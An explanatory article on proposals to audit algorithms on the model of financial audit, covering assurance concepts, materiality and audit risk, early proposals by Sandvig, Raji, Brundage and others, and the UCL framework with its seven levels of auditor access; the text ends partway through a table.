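# Auditing algorithms on the model of financial audit: the early proposals for AI assurance

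## What does a financial auditor do, and what could be borrowed for algorithms?

An algorithm audit examines an algorithmic system, its outputs or the organisation behind it. Around 2020 several researchers proposed modelling such audits on the financial audit, in which an independent accountant gathers evidence about a company's accounts, measures them against set rules and states a conclusion. A group at University College London (UCL) chose four properties for the auditor to examine: explainability (whether people can find out why the system decided as it did), robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it), privacy (whether it exposes personal data) and bias (whether it treats some groups of people worse than others). The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) adopted the accountants' term for this kind of work, "assurance", and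 the five elements they use to define it.

Much of the vocabulary in these proposals comes from auditing standards, where it has fairly exact meanings.

### Why company accounts need an auditor

The directors of a company prepare its accounts, and shareholders and lenders use them to decide whether to buy, sell or lend. These outsiders cannot count the stock in the warehouse or call the customers who supposedly owe the company money. The directors can do both, but they may have reason to make the year look better than it was, since their bonuses and sometimes their jobs depend on the results. Even honest directors have a problem, because readers cannot tell their accounts from those of dishonest ones.

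An auditor is somebody with access to the evidence and no stake in the result. The *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines the purpose of an audit as raising users' confidence in the accounts. The auditor's opinion gives no assurance about the company's future viability or how efficiently its managers run it, so a company can receive a clean opinion and fail a year later even if the auditor made no mistake.

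### The five elements of an assurance engagement

Financial audit is one form of assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules for financial audit, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance about matters other than past financial information. The principles of the International Framework for Assurance Engagements, published with it, apply to both. Under the Framework, every assurance engagement has three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written conclusion.

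For annual accounts, the three parties are the directors, who are responsible for the accounts; the audit firm, which the Framework calls the practitioner; and the intended users, chiefly the shareholders. The directors may be among the users but cannot be the only ones. The directors also take on duties towards the auditor. Before accepting the work, a UK auditor gets management to agree to share all the relevant information it knows of and to give unrestricted access to people inside the company.

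The subject matter of a financial audit is the company's financial position and performance over the year. The IAASB distinguishes this from the information about it, which here is the figures in the accounts. Directors produce those figures and the auditor checks them, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also measures the subject matter. The definition of assurance is not limited to financial matters, and the Framework's examples of subject matter include IT systems, the capacity of a facility and human resource practices.

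Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor measures the subject. For accounts, they are usually a published body of accounting rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. The IAASB rules out vague expectations and requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. Criteria are "reliable" if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. The choice of criteria can change the result. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. The same firm could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

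Audit evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence from outside the company is usually better than evidence from inside, and what auditors observe is usually better than what somebody tells them. A bank's letter confirming a balance is therefore stronger evidence than the finance director's word. Auditors also inspect documents, redo calculations and repeat procedures that the company's staff carried out.

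Finally, the auditor states a conclusion in a written report. This separates assurance from consulting, where an adviser makes recommendations for the client's own use. The IAASB tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on other kinds of work.

### Materiality and the two levels of assurance

Auditors look for material errors and omissions, meaning those that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people relying on the accounts, either alone or added to others. To set a threshold, they often start from a percentage of a figure such as profit. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the standard on materiality, gives the example of 5% of profit before tax for a profit-making manufacturer, which would be £500,000 on a profit of £10 million. The auditor then plans the detailed work around a lower figure, because several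 errors of £200,000 may add up to a material one.

Auditors use the percentage as a starting point for judging what readers care about, but size is not the only consideration. An undisclosed payment of £20,000 to a director, for example, might be material because of who received it.

Auditors can give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, the level that an audit of accounts aims for, is high but not absolute. The auditor gives a positive conclusion, which in the IAASB's model wording reads "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material failure, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the positive conclusion.

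The materiality threshold is the same for reasonable and limited assurance because it depends on what users need to know, not on how thoroughly the auditor looks. If practitioners cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance, they may not switch to limited assurance partway through the engagement.

### Internal controls and the audit risk model

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that a second manager must approve every payment above £10,000. An auditor can test the control by checking whether the second manager approved the payments, or test the detail by comparing individual payments with invoices. Good controls reduce the detailed testing needed, but the auditor must still judge how reliable they are, because staff make mistakes, two people can collude and a senior manager can override the rule.

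Auditors express this trade-off in a simple equation:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material error before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or correct such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it. Inherent and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can change detection risk by doing more or better work.

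Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%. Among 1,000 such companies, material errors arise in the accounts of 800, the companies' controls correct half of these, and 400 sets of accounts reach the auditor with a material error. If the auditor misses 12.5% of those, 50 sets of accounts still contain a material error after the audit, which is 5% of the 1,000.

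How much testing this requires depends on the test. In the simplest case, the auditor draws invoices at random, recognises every faulty one, relies on no other procedure and would regard the account as materially wrong if 5% of its invoices were faulty. The chance of drawing *n* sound invoices in a row from an account with 5% faulty invoices is 0.95 to the power *n*, so the auditor needs 41 sound invoices to bring it below the 12.5% ceiling on detection risk. If the company had no working controls, control risk would rise to 100%, the ceiling would fall to 6.25%, and the auditor would need 55 invoices. If controls stopped nine errors in ten, the ceiling would rise to 62.5% and the auditor would need ten.

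The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, gives a fuller version in an appendix to its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. The appendix in effect splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons, such as this year's sales against last year's, miss the error and the risk that tests of individual items miss it too. If the comparisons would catch half of the errors in the example, the tests of individual items can have a 25% risk of missing an error instead of 12.5%, and 28 invoices are enough.

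The figures are less precise than they look. An auditor sets an inherent risk of 80% by judgement rather than measurement, and the PCAOB offers the equation as a planning aid, not a complete formula. The arithmetic also covers only sampling risk, the chance that the items drawn do not represent the whole. It does not cover the risk of choosing the wrong test, which a larger sample cannot fix. Even an auditor who writes to every customer in the ledger to confirm what they owe will not discover a debt that the ledger leaves out.

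### Independence and the auditor's opinion

An audit is worth little to a shareholder who suspects that the auditor favours the directors. According to the FRC, the accountants' international code of ethics therefore requires two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's judgement, and independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect otherwise. An auditor who owns shares in the client might judge its accounts fairly, but readers cannot know that.

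At the end of the audit, the auditor issues an opinion. If the evidence is sufficient and the accounts contain no material misstatement, the opinion is unmodified, commonly called "clean". Otherwise, the auditor issues one of three modified opinions. Under the IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of the international standard, the choice depends on whether the problem is a misstatement or insufficient evidence, and on whether its effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, touch a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

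| What went wrong | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a material misstatement | Qualified opinion ("except for...") | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion ("except for the possible effects of...") | Disclaimer of opinion |

The bottom row covers a client that withholds evidence. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to the board or its equivalent and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows it and otherwise disclaims an opinion. A company therefore cannot get a clean opinion by hiding its records. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the financial statements as a whole also may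 not give a clean opinion on a single element in the same report.

### From accounts to algorithms

An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning an input into an output. In machine learning, a program derives some of these instructions from examples. The result is a model, which one can treat as a mathematical function *f*.

A tool that screens job applicants receives an input *x* about each person, such as qualifications, years of experience and a test mark. It returns a prediction *f(x)*, such as a score of 0.7 for the chance that the person would do the job well. The true outcome *y* is 1 if the person does the job well and 0 if not. The training data are past cases for which the developer has both *x* and *y*, such as former applicants whom the employer hired and later appraised. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model *f* until its predictions are close to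 the outcomes in those cases. The employer then uses the model on new applicants and interviews, for instance, everyone who scores above 0.6. If the employer turns the others away, it never observes *y* for them, so its records don't show when the tool wrongly scored a good applicant at 0.4, just as the ledger doesn't show the missing debt.

The developer of a hiring tool knows more about it than employers and applicants do, just as directors know more about a company than its shareholders. The developer wants to sell the tool, and knows where the training data came from and which groups the tool did badly on in trials. An employer who buys it sees the sales material and the scores. The applicant sees one rejection, which is not enough to show whether the tool marks down women or older people in general. Neither can check a claim that the tool is fair, though the employer relies on that claim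 and the applicant is affected by the result.

The five elements can at least be applied to this case. The developer would be the responsible party, an outside examiner would be the practitioner, and employers and applicants would be the users. The subject matter might be the tool's treatment of men and women, and the criterion a stated limit on the difference. Test results and records would be the evidence, and the examiner would write a conclusion. How well the accountants' concepts apply to algorithms is disputed.

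The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives the example of a credit-assessment model that may be biased by gender. For a test of detail, an auditor could resubmit applications with only the gender reversed and see whether the decision tends to change. For a test of control, the auditor could review the records of how the developer removed gender, and proxies for it such as first names, from the training data. The first test is easy to run and understand, but a model that never receives the applicant's gender will pass it even if the model penalises career breaks and women take more of them. ICAEW warns that tests of detail alone may not be enough to establish whether a machine-learning system works correctly, and it advises practitioners to concentrate on controls in such cases.

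It adds that many models keep learning from live data and can drift after somebody has examined them, so occasional repeat reviews may suit them better than a single one. But first the practitioner and the client have to agree on what the assurance is about. ICAEW suggests this could be the process by which the developer designed the system, the controls around its operation, the training data, the model's decisions in general, or one decision about one person.

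## Who first proposed auditing algorithms, and what did they mean by it?

The researchers who proposed algorithm audits disagreed about what the auditor should examine, partly because they took the word "audit" from different fields. Social scientists had used it since the 1970s for experiments that detect discrimination by landlords and employers. Engineers used it for checks on how a company builds software, aircraft or medical devices. Only some of the researchers proposing algorithm audits were thinking of financial audits.

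### Experiments that test for discrimination

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) was an early proposal for testing whether platforms such as Google, YouTube and Netflix discriminate by class, race or gender. Its model was the audit study, a field experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the version for employers, researchers write résumés that show equal education and experience, toss a coin to decide whether each carries a name such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", and count the replies. Because chance alone decides which employer sees which name, a large enough gap in the replies suggests that the names caused it.

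An audit study of this kind has little in common with a financial audit apart from the name. The employer does not know about the test, whereas a company's directors agree to give the auditor access before the work starts. The researchers report a difference in treatment, not an opinion on whether anyone meets a standard. They often give it as a simple percentage because the result may go before a judge. Audit studies also waste innocent people's time without their consent, which Sandvig and colleagues consider defensible only when the question is important enough. They mention a Columbia professor who sent New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning in 2001 to study customer service, after which two dozen restaurant owners sued.

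A housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, but an audit of a search engine would single out one company, since Google's market share was as high as 98% in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected organised opposition, and thought the work would resemble investigative reporting more than a survey. They described five ways to audit an algorithm.

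In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm. The precedent dates from 1984, when US regulators ordered airline booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. American Airlines' system, SABRE, had often listed the airline's own flights above shorter and cheaper ones. Modern platforms, however, guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Reading the code also may not be enough to establish what it does. Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, and expert programmers still disagreed about how it worked. Discrimination can also arise from the combination of an algorithm and its data. In a hiring tool, for example, the code that multiplies years of experience by some number looks the same whatever the number is.

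In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users answer questions about what the platform showed them or share their search results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but people misremember, and the sample must include enough members of each group that the platform might treat badly. In a scraping audit, a program queries the platform repeatedly. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to find that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 micro-genres. Neither design assigns anything at random, so it is hard to tell what caused any difference they find.

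The sock puppet audit is closest to the résumé experiment. Programs imitate users who differ in a characteristic the researcher controls. Suppose a researcher sends the hiring tool 1,000 invented résumés, with men's names on a random half and women's names on the rest. The tool passes 150 of the men and 120 of the women, or 30% against 24%. If the tool ignored names, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With only 100 résumés, the same percentages would mean 15 men and 12 women, and a gap that large would arise by chance more than half the time. This is why Sandvig and colleagues thought a few researchers clicking by hand could not test enough cases.

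They preferred the fifth design, the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer humans replace the programs. Its main advantage was legal. They feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because platforms' terms of service often forbid automated use. They found it absurd that the law might forbid a program to act like a person but let a person act like a program. In 2020, in a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a US federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act.

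The great strength of four of the five designs is that they need no help from the company, but they reveal little about why a gap exists or whether the developer's own controls would have caught it. Other researchers continued this work, including Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) in *Auditing Algorithms*, subtitled "Understanding Algorithmic Systems from the Outside In".

### Independent oversight, from plane crashes to accounts

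Starting from the problem of accidents, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in a 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the dangers of faulty, biased or malicious algorithms call for independent oversight. His slides for a London talk, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), gave precedents for oversight at different times: zoning boards review plans before anyone builds, the Federal Reserve monitors banks continuously, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates after a crash. The talk mentioned the external audits that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires of companies only in a list that also included university accreditation and environmental impact statements.

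Shneiderman asked how independent an oversight body is, whether it can subpoena evidence, and whether it can enforce its recommendations. The NTSB is largely independent and can subpoena evidence, but it cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. Its method also depends on somebody noticing a failure, and a hiring tool's wrongful rejections of good applicants are harder to notice than a plane crash. Financial audit fits that problem better because the auditor comes every year, whether or not anyone suspects an error.

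Shneiderman later gave accountants a larger part. His recommendations on a University of Maryland (2020) page list "Accounting firms conduct external audits" separately from compensation by insurers. In a later essay, which Maryland Today summarised, he asked whether the major accounting firms could audit algorithms as they audit the financial statements of listed companies. He was also the second author of a 2021 proposal for independent audits. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* describes the proposal as a combination of risk assessments before harm occurs, audit trails, and enforcement of safety requirements. The audit trails work like flight recorders, recording the circumstances of failures in enough detail to reconstruct what went wrong.

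*Why We Need to Audit Algorithms*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018, made the most direct comparison with accounting. It borrowed the terms "reasonable assurance" and "material misstatement" from financial auditing. It argued that a company's operations and an algorithm are both "black boxes" to outsiders, so algorithms that affect society should face scrutiny comparable to an audit of company accounts. But it did not supply an equivalent of the accounts, which give a company's auditor a set of figures to check.

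### Audits inside the company

Engineers had considered how to vouch for AI software much earlier. Rushby (1988) argued in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, that in many circumstances people should not use such software without "compelling evidence" that they could trust it. The behaviour of many AI programs of the time was hard to predict because programmers built them from rules drawn from human experts and extended those rules by trial and error.

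Rushby proposed separating how well a program should perform from how badly it may perform. In his example, a program for loading cargo planes should fit in about as much as an experienced quartermaster would, but must never put the plane's centre of gravity outside the allowed range. Engineers can specify and test the second requirement exactly, but the first is hard to define. For a hiring tool, the minimum requirement might be that equivalent applications always get the same score. Buyers of critical systems often required checks by a group independent of the developers. Still, by "assurance" Rushby meant engineering techniques for preventing errors and demonstrating quality, which did not include the formal conclusion that an accountant gives to outside users.

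Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, turned this kind of checking into a full audit procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They objected that outside audits usually come after launch, when the product has already harmed people, and that outsiders see only the system's outputs. A company's own employees can examine the training data and stop a product before release. The procedure is a first-party audit, which a company conducts on itself. It measures the product against the company's publicly declared principles, because Raji and colleagues saw no established universal standard to use instead.

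The procedure is called SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues describe an invented consultancy applying these stages to a tool that screens reports of child abuse and a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm. The product team supplies its requirements and confirms the principles it claims to follow, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The stage draws on the idea of "intended use" from medical devices, where a tongue depressor needs far less control than a brain implant. Similarly, the same algorithm could be used to detect cats or tumours, with very different risks.

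In the mapping stage, the auditors record who builds which part of the product and interview them, a practice with precedents in finance and healthcare. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard tool in aerospace and other engineering fields, which lists the foreseeable ways a product can fail and the consequences. A false alarm from the child abuse tool might separate a family, and a missed case might lead to a child's death. The smile detector's failures are milder, but they disproportionately affect autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

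During **artifact collection**, auditors use a checklist, a practice borrowed from aerospace, to make sure that the necessary documents exist. These include a model card, which describes how a model performs and for whom, and a datasheet, which describes where its data came from. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them. About 78% of the faces in the smile detector's dataset belong to people aged 45 or under, which suggests a need to test the detector on older faces. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions because such questions encourage box-ticking.

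During testing, the auditors try inputs they expect to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks from the earlier analysis. They then rate each risk high, medium or low based on how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do.

**Reflection.** Auditors compare the results with the declared principles and agree on remedies with the engineers. The photo booth might go ahead after the team trains the model on more varied faces and lets customers switch the feature on themselves. The company might cancel the child abuse tool. All the documents go into a design history file, a record that makers of medical devices must keep to show how they developed a product. The auditors summarise the file in their report.

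Raji and colleagues mainly borrowed from finance the role of the internal auditor, who checks whether a company's governance works and usually has free access to its people and records. They also recount that auditors in the 1950s still checked automated accounts by hand, "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine the systems themselves. An auditor who looks only at a hiring tool's scores is in a similar position to the auditors of the 1950s.

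The audit team writes mainly for the company's managers and engineers, and shares the company's interests. Raji and colleagues admit that staying objective is hard, and regard internal audits as one check among several. They also do not settle how large a gap in performance between groups is acceptable. A financial auditor settles the corresponding question by setting materiality before the detailed work begins. Without such a threshold, two honest auditors could run the same tests on the same hiring tool and disagree about whether to release it.

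### Outside auditors who check developers' claims

An outsider with inside access would avoid some of these problems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by dozens of researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, lists the auditing of developers by independent third parties first among its ten recommendations. They noted that companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", statements that could turn out false and for which people can weigh evidence. For example, "Our hiring tool's interview rates for men and women differed by less than three percentage points last year" is a much more verifiable claim than "Our hiring tool is fair".

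Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, since it may contain personal data, trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the system. They can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. The proposal is to give the auditor privileged, secure access to the evidence and let everyone else see the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine how well a system protects privacy, how thoroughly the developer tested it, and where the data and labour came from.

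The report cites finance and air travel as industries in which auditing has worked, but does not copy either one's system. It describes four possible arrangements: an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, several agencies within a government, private expert organisations, and an internal audit whose results the company publishes at least in part. The report counts the last as third-party auditing, although the company is auditing itself. For organising the evidence, the report draws on safety engineering, where a safety case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind the argument.

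They acknowledged that nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems, that somebody would have to pay for the audits, and that licensing auditors might not suit a field with so many methods and uses. They therefore recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund such audits. They also noted that companies prefer credible auditors in financial accounting, so reputation helps keep auditors honest. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that auditing builds trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

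### The law, ethical principles and yes-or-no rules

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had less trouble finding criteria because it could use the law. Binns and Gallo (2019) outlined the ICO's plan in *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. One part covered the governance an organisation needs, and the other covered risks specific to AI. After a call for views in March 2019, the ICO published a draft in February 2020. The consultation on it ran until 1 May (ICO, 2020).

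The ICO's *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* accompanied a set of tools and procedures for the regulator's own investigators. Organisations could also audit themselves using the guidance, which included tables of risks and controls. It covered accountability; lawful, fair and transparent processing; security and the use of no more data than necessary; and people's rights over their data. An employer using a hiring tool, for example, would have to show that it had a lawful basis for processing applicants' data and had assessed the risk of discrimination. The ICO said it was not offering general ethical principles. The guidance was not a statutory code, so an organisation could ignore its advice on good practice without penalty if it complied with the law in another way. The final version, in July 2020, dropped "auditing" from its title and became *Guidance on AI and data protection*.

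Many of the things that worry people about algorithms are legal, or at least not clearly illegal. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi proposed checking whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with ethical principles or norms. The auditor could work inside or outside the organisation. They wanted the process to be continuous and constructive, and to treat the algorithm as part of a larger system of people and incentives. They did not think an audit could decide which principles are right, so two companies with different principles could both do well with quite different hiring tools.

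In *The Algorithm Audit* (2021), Shea Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan proposed starting with the people an algorithm affects. The auditor lists each group's interests, assesses the algorithm on measures such as bias, effectiveness and transparency, and fills in a matrix showing how much each measure matters to each interest. For a rejected job applicant with an interest in equal opportunity, the gap between men's and women's interview rates is highly relevant, while the employer may care more about how well the scores predict performance. The matrix shows such conflicts, but deciding how serious a bad result is still takes judgement. They intended the evaluation for regulators and others who want to examine an algorithm before relying on it.

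ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, tried to remove as much of that judgement as possible. Its volunteers draft audit rules that an auditor can answer only with yes or no, according to whether the organisation complies. As in financial audit, it wants auditors to be trained, certified and independent of the client, and it bars a firm from auditing a client it has helped prepare. Yes-or-no rules suit the IAASB's demand for criteria that different practitioners apply consistently. Two auditors will probably agree on whether a developer has documented the source of its training data, but they will agree on whether the tool is fair only if someone has already defined fairness as a measurable limit. The box-ticking that Raji and colleagues warned about also remains a risk.

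| Proposal | Who audits | What they examine | Criteria | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandvig and colleagues | Outside researchers | Mainly a platform's outputs | Absence of harmful discrimination | The public, policymakers and courts |
| Shneiderman | Independent boards and agencies, later also accounting firms | Plans, running systems and failures | Depends on the oversight body | Regulators and the public |
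| Raji and colleagues | The company's own audit team | The product and how the company develops it | The company's declared principles | Managers and engineers |
| Brundage and colleagues | Mainly independent third parties | Developers' claims | The claim itself or an outside standard | Users, regulators and other developers |
| ICO | The regulator, or the organisation itself | Use of personal data in AI | Data protection law | The regulator and the organisation's staff |
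| Mökander and Floridi | Internal or external auditors | An organisation's behaviour and systems | Ethical principles or norms | The organisation and those it affects |
| Brown, Davidovic and Hasan | Assessors for regulators or other interested parties | An algorithm in its social setting | The interests of the people affected | Regulators and others doing due diligence |
| ForHumanity | Certified independent auditors | An organisation's systems, records and controls | Yes-or-no rules | Customers, regulators and the public |

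Of the proposals in the table, only ForHumanity's takes external financial audit as its main model. The UCL researchers did draw the comparison in the abstract of *Towards algorithm auditing*, predicting that governments, business and society would require algorithm audits "as with financial audits". Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, with other researchers, later proposed a "criterion audit" patterned on financial audit. Using finance as a model still leaves much undecided, because audit systems vary widely. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of audits in finance, the environment and health, found their institutional design "far from monolithic".

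## How does the University College London framework work?

The UCL framework covers an algorithm from the collection of its training data to the certificate that may follow an audit. Adriano Koshiyama, Emre Kazim, Philip Treleaven and their colleagues published it as a working paper in 2021, a magazine article in 2022 and a longer journal article in 2024. They started from expensive failures, two of which appear in the 2021 abstract of *Towards algorithm auditing*: Knight Capital lost about $450 million through a glitch in its trading algorithm, and Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool after it showed bias against women.

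Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, define the practice as "assessing, mitigating, and assuring an algorithm's legality, ethics, and safety". Mitigating means repairing faults, which a financial auditor leaves to the company. They compare algorithm auditing with financial audit mainly in terms of demand, which they expected a new industry to meet. For the method, they named software certification as the most relevant precedent. Koshiyama and Kazim also co-founded Holistic AI, which sells audits of AI systems, so they stood to gain from the industry they predicted.

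### Four activities and five stages

The framework has four activities. Development means building and documenting the system, assessment means evaluating how it behaves, and mitigation means improving it. Assurance means declaring that the system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. Accountants use "assurance" more broadly, for the whole engagement, including gathering evidence.

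Development has five stages. The developer of the hiring tool first collects records of past employees and decides what the tool should predict, such as a good appraisal after one year (data and task set-up). The developer then turns each record into inputs such as years of experience (feature pre-processing) and compares several candidate models (model selection). Next, the developer chooses the score that earns an interview, adds tools that explain the scores and shows the results to the employer (post-processing and reporting). Finally, the tool goes live with some monitoring (deployment). Real projects move back and forth between these stages. For instance, a developer who finds that the scores depend heavily on one odd variable may have to go back to the data.

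A table in *Towards algorithm auditing* sets the stages against the four audit targets. In slightly simplified wording, it reads:

| Stage | Explainability | Robustness | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and task set-up | Collection and labelling of data | Accuracy of data | Balance of groups in the data | Data protection impact assessment |
| Feature pre-processing | Dictionary of variables | Construction of input variables | Fair representations | Data minimisation |
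| Model selection | Complexity of the model | Validation of the model | Fairness constraints | Differential privacy |
| Post-processing and reporting | Extra explanation tools | Adversarial testing | Bias metrics | Model inversion |
| Deployment | Interface and documentation | Detection of drift, continuous integration | Live monitoring of bias metrics | Limits on users' queries |

For the hiring tool, an auditor working down the bias column would count the men and women in the training records and check whether the inputs reveal gender indirectly. The auditor would then check whether the developer limited the gap between men and women during training, measure the gap in the finished tool, and keep measuring it after launch.

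The table is more useful as an overview than as an audit programme because it mixes the developer's tasks with the auditor's tests. The privacy column, for example, includes differential privacy, which protects people by adding random noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. It also includes model inversion, an attack that reconstructs personal data from the model's answers. The table gives no limits, so an auditor can use it to choose what to examine but not as a set of criteria in the accountants' sense.

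### Why these four targets?

Koshiyama and colleagues noted that researchers used the name "trustworthy AI" for five themes: explainability, fairness, privacy, robustness and governance. They targeted the first four because they thought these were the "most mature and impactful" from an engineering point of view, and they treated governance separately.

The UCL group drew on the 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had a longer list of seven requirements. Three of these have no direct counterpart among the UCL targets: human oversight, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment. The 2024 article covers them under "non-technical governance", which includes setting out who makes decisions and who is liable, training staff, keeping humans involved, and assessing social and environmental effects. The framework combines these checks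 with the technical audit only at the assurance step.

The split makes sense because an auditor can compute the gap between men's and women's interview rates, but has no formula for whether recruiters feel free to overrule a score. But it also means a hiring tool can do well on all four targets even if nobody at the company ever questions its decisions.

The group also had trouble deciding where to put the most basic question about a tool, whether it works. The 2022 and 2024 articles treat accuracy as part of robustness, but the group's summary of *Towards algorithm auditing* for the OECD's AI website lists five risks, with "efficacy" separate from robustness. This seems an improvement, because a hiring tool that picked candidates at random would treat men and women alike, leak no personal data and be very easy to explain, but would be useless to the employer.

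### The seven levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on how much the developer reveals. The UCL group preferred to describe this access on a scale of seven levels. Writers on AI often distinguish only "black-box" access, where the auditor can try inputs and observe outputs, from "white-box" access, where the auditor sees everything.

To see how the scale works, suppose a developer trained the hiring tool on the records of 1,000 people, 600 men and 400 women, whom an employer had hired and later appraised. The tool again recommends an interview for everyone who scores above 0.6.

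At level 1, **process access**, the auditor cannot run the tool and relies on checklists and documents. The auditor can learn where the records came from, why the developer chose each input, and whether anyone compared the results for men and women. If the developer says it removed gender from the data, the auditor cannot check whether this changed the scores. The UCL group considered this level suitable for low-risk uses.

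At level 2, **model access**, the auditor can run the tool on invented applicants and may also have a list of the variables and their ranges. The group calls this a "black box". The auditor can change one input at a time to see which ones matter, look for tiny changes that reverse a decision, and try to extract personal data. The résumé experiments that Sandvig and colleagues proposed for platforms need only this level of access. The developer doesn't have to share any data, and software can do most of the testing, but invented applicants may not resemble real ones.

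Level 3, **input access**, adds the real inputs from the training data but not the outcomes, so the auditor cannot tell how often the scores are right. The auditor runs the 1,000 employees' records through the tool and finds that it passes 360 of the 600 men and 180 of the 400 women, or 60% against 45%. If gender is not one of the inputs, the auditor must get it from another source. The auditor can also build a simpler model that imitates the tool to help explain it, and test whether an attacker could discover that a particular person's record was in the training data.

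At level 4, **outcome access**, the auditor also sees the appraisals. Suppose they show that 400 of the men and 250 of the women did the job well. The tool passed 320 of these men (80%) but only 150 of these women (60%), so its rejection rate for good performers was twice as high among women as among men. If instead only 200 women had done the job well and the tool had passed 160 of them, it would have passed 80% of the good performers of each sex. An auditor at level 3 cannot distinguish between these two cases, because the interview rates are 60% and 45% in both.

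The auditor can also use outcomes to check whether the link between inputs and performance has changed over time, and to build alternative models for comparison. But outcomes are imperfect evidence, because an appraisal is a manager's opinion and the employer has appraisals only for people it hired.

At level 5, **parameter control**, the auditor can change the numbers inside the model but doesn't know what type of model it is or what goal the developer trained it to achieve. The auditor can test whether slight changes to these numbers would alter the decisions or the gap between men and women, and can assess how easily a competitor could steal what the tool does.

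Level 6, **learning goal**, reveals the objective that the model was trained to optimise. The auditor might discover, for example, that the developer treated interviewing a weak applicant as a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. The auditor can retrain the tool on its real objective and see how much accuracy it would lose if the gap had to be smaller. The model's design, such as its number of artificial neurons, remains secret.

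At level 7, **white box**, the auditor sees everything that the developer sees. The auditor might find that the tool deducts points for career breaks, trace the deduction to the training records, and check whether the developer rejected another model that worked as well without the deduction. The developer would probably want agreements on confidentiality, data sharing and intellectual property before giving this access.

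At higher levels, the developer gives up more secrecy and gets a more detailed and accurate report. The 2024 article also suggests a typical application and an appropriate kind of oversight for each level:

| Level | Information concealed | Detail of the feedback | Typical application | Appropriate oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Very high | Low | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
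| 2. Model | High | Medium | Cyber security | External audit or certification |
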